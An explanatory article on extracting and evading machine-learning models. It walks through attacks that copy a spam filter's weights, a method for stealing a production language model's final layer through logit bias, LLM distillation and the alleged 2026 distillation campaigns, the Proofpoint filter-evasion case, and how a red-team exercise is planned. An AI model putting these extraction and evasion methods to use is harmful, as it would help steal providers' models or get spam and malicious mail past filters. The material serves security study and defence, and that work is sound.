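| Message (a, b, c) | Probability returned | Score after inversion | Number recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.018 | −4 | constant: −4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | weight of a: −2 − (−4) = 2 |
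| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0067 | −5 | weight of b: −5 − (−4) = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | weight of c: −1 − (−4) = 3 |

The attacker has four equations for four unknown numbers, so the copy is exact. With the probabilities rounded as in the table, each recovered number is still within 0.003 of the true one. If the service rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would get weights of about 1.90, −0.70 and 2.90, which would still be accurate enough for most spammers.

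Returning only the decision helps more. All four messages score below 0, so the filter would let them all through and the attacker would learn almost nothing. The attacker would have to search for the points where the decision flips. Raising a alone flips it at a = 2, and raising c alone flips it at c = 4/3. With a held at 3, raising b flips it back at b = 2. These three points fix the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't matter because a filter with 4, −2, 6 and −8 makes the same decisions. At ten queries per point, the search takes about 30 queries instead of four, and the result is approximate.

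### Prediction services in 2016

The toy calculation works for any model of this kind, called logistic regression. A model with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to extract it, however much data its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the minimum price of Google's prediction service at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, extracting any of them would have cost less than ten cents. Some services let customers charge others for each query to their models, and any buyer who needed more than d + 1 answers would have saved money by extracting the model first.

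To test real services without stealing anyone else's model, the researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, a smaller machine-learning company, and then attacked them from outside. Copying two logistic regression models at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two decision trees at BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. The longest attack took 35 minutes, and all four copies matched the originals' outputs on every input tested.

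Decision trees needed another method, because their answers do not change smoothly with the input. A tree applies a series of tests (such as whether c exceeds 2) until it reaches an endpoint, which has its own label and confidence value. An attacker can recognise many endpoints by their distinctive confidence values. The attacker can then reconstruct the tests by changing one feature at a time and seeing when the confidence value changes.

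Equation solving also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, where 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target more than 99.9% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues assumed that a service returned only labels, they could still match several types of model on over 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. Withholding confidence values therefore makes extraction harder but still possible. The models were small even for 2016, and the attackers usually knew the type of model.

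### Why a trained copy stops short of the original

For a larger network, attackers usually train a surrogate instead of solving equations. Jagielski and colleagues tested this approach on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had about 130,000 public photographs and asked the target to label them. The best surrogate classified 64.5% of test images correctly, compared with 62.5% for a model trained in the same way on the photographs' original labels. The target's labels were therefore more useful for training than the human annotators' labels, but the surrogate was still far less accurate than the target, which scored 84.2%.

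Surrogates got much closer on an easier task. The target classified small pictures into ten classes with 95.75% accuracy. An attacker with plenty of unlabelled pictures got a surrogate to 88% accuracy with only 250 queries, and to 93.3% with 4,000. Without the unlabelled pictures, 4,000 queries gave 86.5%. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker can learn, unless we also know what data the attacker already has.

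High fidelity turned out to be harder. Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker with every advantage, including the target's training data and settings, and repeated the training on small pictures of clothing. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Using the same initial random weights and the same order of examples raised agreement only to 93.7%, because small variations in graphics processors' arithmetic still made the results differ. On adversarial examples, agreement was between 65% and 74%.

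*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4% as the maximum fidelity reached in that setting. Jagielski and colleagues also reached 97.6% on pictures of house numbers, where the target was right 97.4% of the time. Two models that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree, so high fidelity on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a surrogate has copied the target's mistakes.

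Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights directly, so that the copy would reproduce the target's mistakes too. Their targets had one hidden layer of the neurons described above. If an attacker changes the input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. By measuring the size of the bend in different directions, the attacker can work out the weights into that neuron, up to a common factor. After doing this for every neuron, the attacker can find the last layer by solving linear equations.

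Copying a handwritten-digit recognition network with 12,500 weights took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images. Copying one with 100,000 weights took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the target on two images. In a refined version of the attack, every adversarial example computed on the copy also fooled the target, a much higher success rate than with the rough surrogates in the evasion experiments.

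The method needs answers with full 64-bit precision and inputs that the attacker can vary as finely as desired. It does not work on deeper networks, because the attacker cannot easily tell which layer caused a bend, and small errors in one layer grow in the next. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks can't practically be copied through queries alone. A designer can make a network that outputs 0 on all but 1 in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values that a feature can take and k grows with the size of the network. With 256 values and k = 10, the attacker might need about 10²⁴ queries to find a nonzero output.

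### The last layer of a production language model

Commercial language models meet almost none of these conditions. They have many layers, take text instead of finely adjustable numbers, and return rounded answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore attacks only the final layer, which performs a simple computation.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. It first turns the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector v. The final layer is a table of weights W with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score per token, and a fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

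z = W v

The weakness is that h is much smaller than the vocabulary. The open model LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192, depending on the version.

For example, suppose a toy language model has four tokens and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with the hidden vector (3, 1) gets the scores (3, 1, 4, 5), and one with (1, 2) gets (1, 2, 3, 0). A prompt with (4, 3) gets (4, 3, 7, 5), which is the sum of the other two answers. Every answer the model can give is a combination of the first two, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (3, 1) and (1, 2). Someone who sees only the scores can count the independent answers, find two, and conclude that h = 2.

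The same answers also reveal W, within a limit. Placed side by side as the columns of a table Q, the first two answers satisfy

Q = W H

where H is the unknown 2 × 2 table of hidden vectors. The attacker thus has W multiplied by some unknown H. More queries do not help to remove it, because for any invertible table G, the pair WG and G⁻¹v gives exactly the same scores as W and v.

Because of rounding, no real answer is an exact combination of the others. So Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the variation drops almost to nothing. On five of six open models of known size, they found h to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of the official 768, and closer inspection showed that the model did use only 757 dimensions.

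Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use the two features together to reconstruct the missing scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five of its models.

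| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Where the table gives an estimate, the researchers did not extract the layer, to protect the weights. They also agreed not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5 models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the size at about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

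According to the web page that accompanies *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its service after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined logit bias with probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

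The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They also doubted that anyone could extend the method to a second layer, since it relies on the last step being a plain multiplication. But they did learn a fact about size that OpenAI had kept secret, for a few dollars or a few hundred, using features that nobody had thought of as sensitive.

### Distillation and reasoning traces

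Someone who wants a language model's abilities does not need its weights. The attacker collects prompts and the teacher's answers to them, and starts from a student that can already read and write. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

−[ ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

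where P is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A term is close to 0 if the student already expected the teacher's token, and large if it didn't.

Reasoning traces are valuable because they add informative terms to this sum. A trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before its final answer. A teacher asked for 17 × 24 may return only "408", which gives a student little to learn beyond the number itself. A trace that reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" trains the student on each step of a method that also works for other numbers. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* cites earlier experiments in which students trained on traces did substantially better at reasoning than students trained on final answers alone.

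For this reason, most providers of closed models hide the full trace and show users a summary. Summaries seem to be only a partial defence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 in which distillation at first appeared to have failed but still benefited the student after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers.

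*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. A distilled model can therefore learn its teacher's skills but answer dangerous requests that the teacher refuses.

### Does imitation copy ability or only style?

In 2023, people had good reason to doubt that distillation was much of a threat, although several groups claimed that small open models they had trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) also trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

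The imitators learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's manner, but on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming they did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help. Asked to explain a machine learning technique, one imitator produced a tidy list in which every point was wrong. Crowd workers often missed the imitators' mistakes. About 70 of them compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

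Gudibande and colleagues' findings were narrower than their title suggests. When they trained a model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs like those in the factual test, its accuracy rose sharply, coming close to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger model also helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that broad imitation would require either a much better base model or an enormous and more varied set of answers.

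Both have since become easier to get. The companies accused of distillation in 2026 have strong models of their own and allegedly collected far more answers. Anthropic's allegation of February 2026 concerns 16 million exchanges. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, they would contain about 100 times as much text as Gudibande and colleagues used. Anthropic also says the campaigns concentrated on a few skills, such as coding and reasoning, and narrow imitation had worked in 2023.

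*Hiding in Plain Sight*, citing work from 2025, states that distilled models have matched and sometimes surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost. The experiments on Claude, GPT and Gemini are closer to an attacker's real position because the full traces were hidden, and they showed smaller gains. The evidence suggests that a capable developer can acquire particular skills by distillation. It doesn't overturn the 2023 result, so a weak model trained on assorted chats will probably still sound more capable than it is.

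### The campaigns alleged in 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about competition with China. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI used the letter to accuse the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. It also described Chinese firms that used intermediaries to get around access restrictions.

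On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It attributed the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", based on IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

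The numbers grew over the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest campaign against it so far, and in September it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of those laboratories.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
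|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The February post gives no dates for the campaigns, and the September counts cover periods of different lengths, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from these figures. Exchanges also vary in length, from a single line to a long programming session.

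On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accused these companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies' claim that distillation was the "critical core" of how the companies develop models. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

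Some copying would leave no trace in a provider's records. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) points to developers who buy other people's conversations with a model. Gudibande and colleagues showed in 2023 that a team can gather a large collection of ChatGPT's answers without querying it.

### The replies, and what outsiders have checked

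The accused companies said little at first. In February, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that CNN had asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment, and that DeepSeek had not yet responded publicly to OpenAI's accusations. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request from the Chinese state-affiliated newspaper Global Times by press time.

The Chinese government has denied the accusations. When the US State Department raised the matter with other governments in the spring, TechRadar cited an earlier denial by the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said that Beijing placed great importance on protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according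 to Martindale's article.

Others have defended distillation itself. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He argued that distillation is standard across the industry and that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself, so his argument does not address the alleged fake accounts. More awkwardly for the accusers, Computer Weekly pointed out that many people have accused American developers of training their models on other people's work without permission.

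Some of the accusation's claims are better supported than others. Anthropic has the logs, so it is in a good position to know how many exchanges took place. Linking the accounts to particular companies takes more inference. The February post describes the evidence for those links but does not include the records, so readers cannot repeat the analysis. The US agencies may have their own evidence, but the US government is a party to the dispute. EconoTimes's comparison of the disclosures mentions no examination of the logs by a neutral party. By contrast, OpenAI checked Carlini and colleagues' results against the true sizes of its models.

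Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this to argue for continued limits on chip exports to China. This is the most politically important claim and the least supported. It might be true, but the post contains no measurement of how much any Chinese model gained. Only the accused companies could measure that, by training the same model with and without the disputed exchanges.

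## Why a model without a bug can still be exploited

The toy filter's code contains no mistakes. An attacker can still copy the filter with four queries and use a fifth to deliver the advertisement it had blocked. Someone checking the logs afterwards would find that the program had computed all five answers correctly.

A bug here means a place where software departs from its specification. The general argument then has four steps:

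1. A code review checks whether a program meets its specification.
2. For most of the inputs that a learned model could receive, no specification lays down the right output.
3. An evasion attack needs only an input that the model gets wrong, and an extraction attack needs only answers that carry information about the model.
4. Correct code therefore rules out neither attack.

The specification of a program that sorts a list of names determines the correct output for every possible list, so any wrong output is a bug, and a reviewer can hope to find the faulty line. A specification for the toy filter might contain the formula, the training procedure and a target, such as catching 95% of the spam in a test set, but none of these determines how the filter should classify the spammer's reworded advertisement. Nor could anyone list the right answer for every input, because a model can have too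 many possible inputs. For example, the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, with 256 levels for each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, has about 7,400 digits.

A filter that never made a mistake would be immune to evasion, but an attacker could still extract its weights from its answers.

A particular model may still be hard to attack. The toy filter provably resists any change smaller than 1/6, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks can't practically be copied through queries. But those guarantees come from analysing the function that the weights define, so a reviewer who had only confirmed that the code was correct could not have given them.

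### Equal scores, different models

A good test result does not make up for the missing specification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such a result as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the same source as its training data, and examines how much that contract leaves open. The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the test data.

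Suppose, for example, that in all the mail used to train and test the toy filter, the number of sales words happened to equal the number of links (a = c). The weights (2, −1, 3) and (3, −1, 2) would then both give each message the score 5a − b − 4, so no test on that mail could distinguish the two filters. But a message with no sales words, one private word and two links per hundred words would score 1 with the first set of weights and be flagged, while the second set would score it −1 and deliver it. The owner might end up with either filter, depending on something as arbitrary as the starting weights.

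D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in real image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet photographs and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

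Another test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. On average, two copies disagreed on 50.9% of these pictures, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The gap remained among thirty copies of a larger model trained on far more images, although they disagreed less often (25.3% and 9.4%).

Models for other tasks behaved similarly. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Language models that rated sentence similarity all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on their test, but some associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than others. The correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A code reviewer could not have found these differences, because the code was the same for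 every version.

None of these tests was an attack. D'Amour and colleagues came closest to one in a mathematical analysis of a simplified network whose first layer has random weights. An adversary who knows those weights can choose one small shift that, added to every input, roughly triples the network's error. That shift hardly affects other networks with the same test error. In the attacks on Amazon's and Google's models, by contrast, adversarial examples made on a rough copy usually fooled the target. These results can both hold if some weaknesses come from chance in a single training run and others from the data.

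To narrow the gap, D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers write down the behaviour an application needs and test for it directly. The second step of the argument therefore describes specifications as people usually write them, and it applies less when a model's owner specifies and tests its behaviour carefully.

### Features that really do predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace many of the weaknesses to the data. In their framework, a feature f is any number computed from an input x, scaled so that its average is 0. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

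average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The toy filter's count of private words is probably such a feature. Letters from friends contain more of these words than advertisements do, so the count helps sort ordinary mail, but a spammer can add the words at will. The filter still learns to rely on the count, because training rewards anything that reduces errors on the training mail.

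Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image classifiers also rely on such features, including ones that people cannot see. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, and then changed its label to that class. For example, a picture that people would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". In one version they picked the new class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. They then trained new classifiers on the altered pictures and tested them on normal pictures with the correct labels.

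| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifier's accuracy of 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, suggests that the tiny alterations contained patterns that help to tell real cats from other things. If the alterations had exploited meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one could not have learned anything from them about real pictures. The fixed rule makes the test especially strict, because a classifier that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats.

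Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears more directly on code review. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep, as far as possible, only the features used by a classifier that had gone through adversarial training. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a model that was much harder to attack than ordinary training on the originals did. The improvement came from the data, because the training method was the same in both cases and normally produces a vulnerable model.

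Several researchers replied in the online journal Distill, and the original team answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). Gabriel Goh had shown that when the new class is random, the alterations can add a little of the visible content that people use. The team agreed, and pointed out that under the fixed rule this content would lower the new classifier's accuracy. Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier was simply learning to imitate the old one, as in distillation. The team replied that the result also held when the two classifiers had different designs, and that imitation could only help with real pictures if the imitated features were useful.

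In his reply, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other models, and a new classifier could not learn to recognise real pictures from them. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such examples exist and clarified that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Researchers have continued to propose other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

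In this debate, a "bug" is a flaw in what the model learned, such as a pattern that occurs only by accident in the training data, rather than an error in the code. A code reviewer would therefore miss the weakness whichever side was right. The cause matters more when repairing the model. Better training might remove accidental patterns, but a model that gives up useful features may become less accurate. This is one possible reason for the accuracy losses that Bunzel measured in robust image classifiers.

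### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, security consultants at Silent Break Security, combined extraction and evasion against a commercial spam filter, Proofpoint Email Protection. They presented the work in a conference talk, *42*. The filter put scores from its machine-learning spam engine in each email's header, which mail programs normally hide. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes using collections of scored messages to build a "copy-cat model". From the copy, they learned how to write messages that would get better scores from the real engine.

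On 30 March 2020 the case was added to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2019-20634. The record from MITRE, which runs the catalogue, describes both copying the model and crafting emails, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". It lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

That figure comes from a standard formula. The record lists a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so the rating in effect covers the extraction but leaves out the evasion, which was the point of the attack. If the record had also listed a low impact on integrity, the score would have been 4.8, which counts as medium.

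Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) did not dispute that outsiders could copy the model, but argued that they would gain little. The score they had copied was an interim value, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its model in real time for each recipient. The copied engine handled only spam, not viruses.

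These points make the attack less alarming, but they do not show how well it worked. Someone who knows what improves an interim score probably also knows something about the final decision, unless the other engines offset that score. Changing the rules every five minutes may also leave the copied weights unchanged. Proofpoint gave no figures on how the crafted messages performed against the complete system. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the live system did not detect the messages, but it gives no figures either.

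### Was the exposed header a bug?

Proofpoint included the scores in the email header on purpose. Customers used them to see how the product had judged their mail, and could switch them off. The software worked as its makers intended, so the header was not a bug by the narrow definition.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The cause may be a software defect, a design decision or a setting. The exposed scores fit that definition. According to Proofpoint, they could reach outsiders in bounce messages, which some customers' mail servers returned when an address did not exist. Its main advice was to change a setting so that the product would stop mail to such addresses earlier.

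This makes the case a less clear example of the argument than it first appears. A code review that covered configuration could have caught the problem if the reviewers had a rule against showing scores to strangers. Fixing the setting would have removed the easiest way to copy the model. But the review would not have shown which words the model favoured, and an attacker could still have looked for them by watching which messages got through.

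The CVE record suggests that a catalogue of software faults is poorly suited to weaknesses in models. The structured fields for vendor, product, version and type of weakness all contain "n/a". The description covers the product "through 2019-09-08", so an administrator cannot tell from it whether a system installed later is safe, but Proofpoint's response lists all versions as affected.

Musser and colleagues report on a July 2022 workshop that discussed such difficulties. Developers can usually patch an ordinary software flaw, but fixing a flaw in a model may require retraining, which can make the model worse at its normal work. Some flaws in models may have no fix. A weakness may disappear within days if the model is updated continuously, and it may affect only some customised versions of the model. People may also disagree about what counts as an attack, since someone who wears sunglasses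 may defeat a face-recognition system without meaning to.

The participants nevertheless thought that existing systems, including CVE and its severity scores, were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities, and saw no need for separate ones. The Proofpoint case gives this view some support, since it was recorded in the CVE catalogue. But its CVE severity score doesn't account for the half of the attack that AVID files under "Adversarial Example".

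### If any unwanted behaviour counts as a bug

Many people would call it a bug if a filter delivered obvious spam, even if its code was correct. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* uses "model debugging" in this sense, to mean finding and correcting errors in a model's mechanisms and predictions. If every exploitable error is a bug, a model without bugs cannot be evaded, so the claim that such a model can still be exploited is wrong about evasion.

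This usage has some merit, since a company may be more likely to fix a problem once someone has filed it as a bug. But it doesn't help the code reviewer, because these bugs arise from the weights and someone still has to examine the model's answers to find them. It also doesn't address extraction, which works just as well on a model that makes no errors.

A better response is to put more of the desired behaviour into the specification. An owner could require, for example, that adding private words never lowers a message's spam score. The toy filter breaks this rule because it gives private words a weight of −1, which anyone can see by inspecting the weights. Retraining without negative weights would stop spammers from lowering their scores by adding private words, though they could still lower them by cutting sales words and links. But nobody can check a requirement like "deliver no spam"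 by inspecting the code or the weights, because whether a message is spam depends on what its recipients think of it.

### Easier ways in

Security specialists object, more practically, that attackers rarely need anything as clever as an adversarial example. In his Schneier on Security essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, first published in May 2020, Bruce Schneier gives the example of a stop sign. Researchers have used stickers to make a classifier read such a sign as a speed limit. A hacker who got into the system could swap the two labels, and even a model that resisted every sticker would then give the wrong answer. Someone who can steal a model through careful queries can also probably steal it more easily by breaking into the computer that stores it. Schneier compares this with cryptography, where attackers seldom break the mathematics because the surrounding software is so much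 weaker.

He does not conclude that owners can ignore attacks on the model. These attacks use the system as its makers intended, so they are safer for the attacker than hacking and may be easier to repeat at scale. The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026 fit that description, since none required a break-in.

Schneier also expected the science to improve until the software around a model became the weakest link. That had not happened by October 2025, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 recent defences for language models. His advice to review the code and configuration first is still sound for many organisations. A company whose administration page has a default password should fix that before it works on gradient-based attacks. But a clean review does not show that the model is safe.

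### When robustness is worth its cost

Even an owner who accepts that a model is exploitable may decide not to make it robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, support that decision for most companies, with a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If a successful attack costs the owner no more than an ordinary error, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only if

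z < A × p

For a model with 95% accuracy and a 1% rate of attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. The robust image classifiers in Bunzel's comparison lost more than that on average in every test.

An attack can do more harm than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, but a fraudster may already have sent it abroad. Their formula also favours robust models by assuming that they do as well on attacked inputs as on normal ones. The CIFAR-10 classifiers under the 8/255 limit averaged only 53.4% accuracy under attack, and lost 7.6 points on normal pictures. If 1% of inputs are attacks and all of them succeed against the ordinary model, such a robust model breaks even when an attack does about 14 times as much harm as an ordinary error (0.99 × 7.6 ÷ (0.01 × 53.4)). A bank might well face that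 ratio, but a service that sorts holiday photographs probably doesn't. The extra cost of training would raise the threshold further.

Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper measures where possible, such as making users identify themselves, adding hand-written rules, or retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. They reviewed eight well-known cases and found that such measures would have dealt with most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. A fingerprint check or in-person registration would have made that much harder. Raff and colleagues also rated the Proofpoint case as low risk, because the attack did not affect the other parts of the filter. They based that judgment on Proofpoint's own response, so it is not independent confirmation.

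Researchers found that adding certain harmless text to malicious files made the antivirus product Cylance classify them as safe. Restricting access was not an option because anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so Raff and colleagues saw robust machine learning as one of the few workable defences. They also recommend it for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products.

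Their view of extraction looks weaker now than it did in 2023. They doubted that anyone would bother to steal a model, since building one might cost no more and a copy would always lag behind the original. If the allegations of 2026 are even roughly accurate, several well-funded companies considered it worthwhile. They acknowledge that the ratings in their risk table are partly a matter of judgement, but the table classes evasion by outsiders as "realistic", and they expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies secure everything else.

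Their case against robust models is therefore compatible with the claim that correct code does not rule out evasion or extraction. Most of the measures they recommend limit what an attacker can do with a model that still has weaknesses. They and Schneier do show that a weakness may not be worth an attacker's effort to exploit or an owner's money to fix. A code review can't determine whether it is worth it either, because that depends on how many attempts an attack takes and what a success is worth. An attack on the toy filter takes five queries, and the spammer in the earlier threat model had 500.

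## How a red-team exercise is planned, run and scored

Five queries are enough to defeat the toy filter because it has only four numbers to find. A full-sized filter may have weights for tens of thousands of words, and nobody can tell from its code how many attempts a spammer would need. Its owner can estimate this by having a red team play the spammer and count its attempts.

Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams have few formal procedures compared with their counterparts in cybersecurity, so practice varies. An exercise that covers both extraction and evasion needs roughly these stages:

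| Stage | What it delivers | When the team stops |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and scope | Signed rules of engagement | Before starting, if the owner of any affected system has not agreed |
| Goal, access and budget | A threat model with a test for success | Before starting, if nobody can agree on what counts as success |
| Reconnaissance | A list of what an outsider can learn and reach | When the planned time is up, or an easier way in makes the rest unnecessary |
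| Extraction | A surrogate with a measured fidelity | When more queries no longer improve it, or its share of the budget is gone |
| Offline evasion | Inputs that fool the surrogate | When there are enough of them to use up the remaining queries |
| Evasion on the target | A log of every success and failure | When the budget is gone, or at once if real users are at risk |
| Evidence and report | Findings that the owner can reproduce | When the owner has reproduced them |
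| Repair and retest | Results of old and new attacks on the repaired system | When the owner accepts the risk that remains |

### Before the first query

A red team's queries look like an attacker's, so the team needs written permission before it starts. If another company hosts the model, that company has to agree too, as OpenAI did before Carlini and colleagues attacked its models. The rules of engagement state which systems, accounts and dates are involved, how the team will store what it obtains, and whom to call if something breaks. Sinha and colleagues suggest estimating at this point what each AI component is worth to the business and how likely anyone is to attack it. If testers may have to read disturbing material, the plan should limit their exposure and offer them support afterwards.

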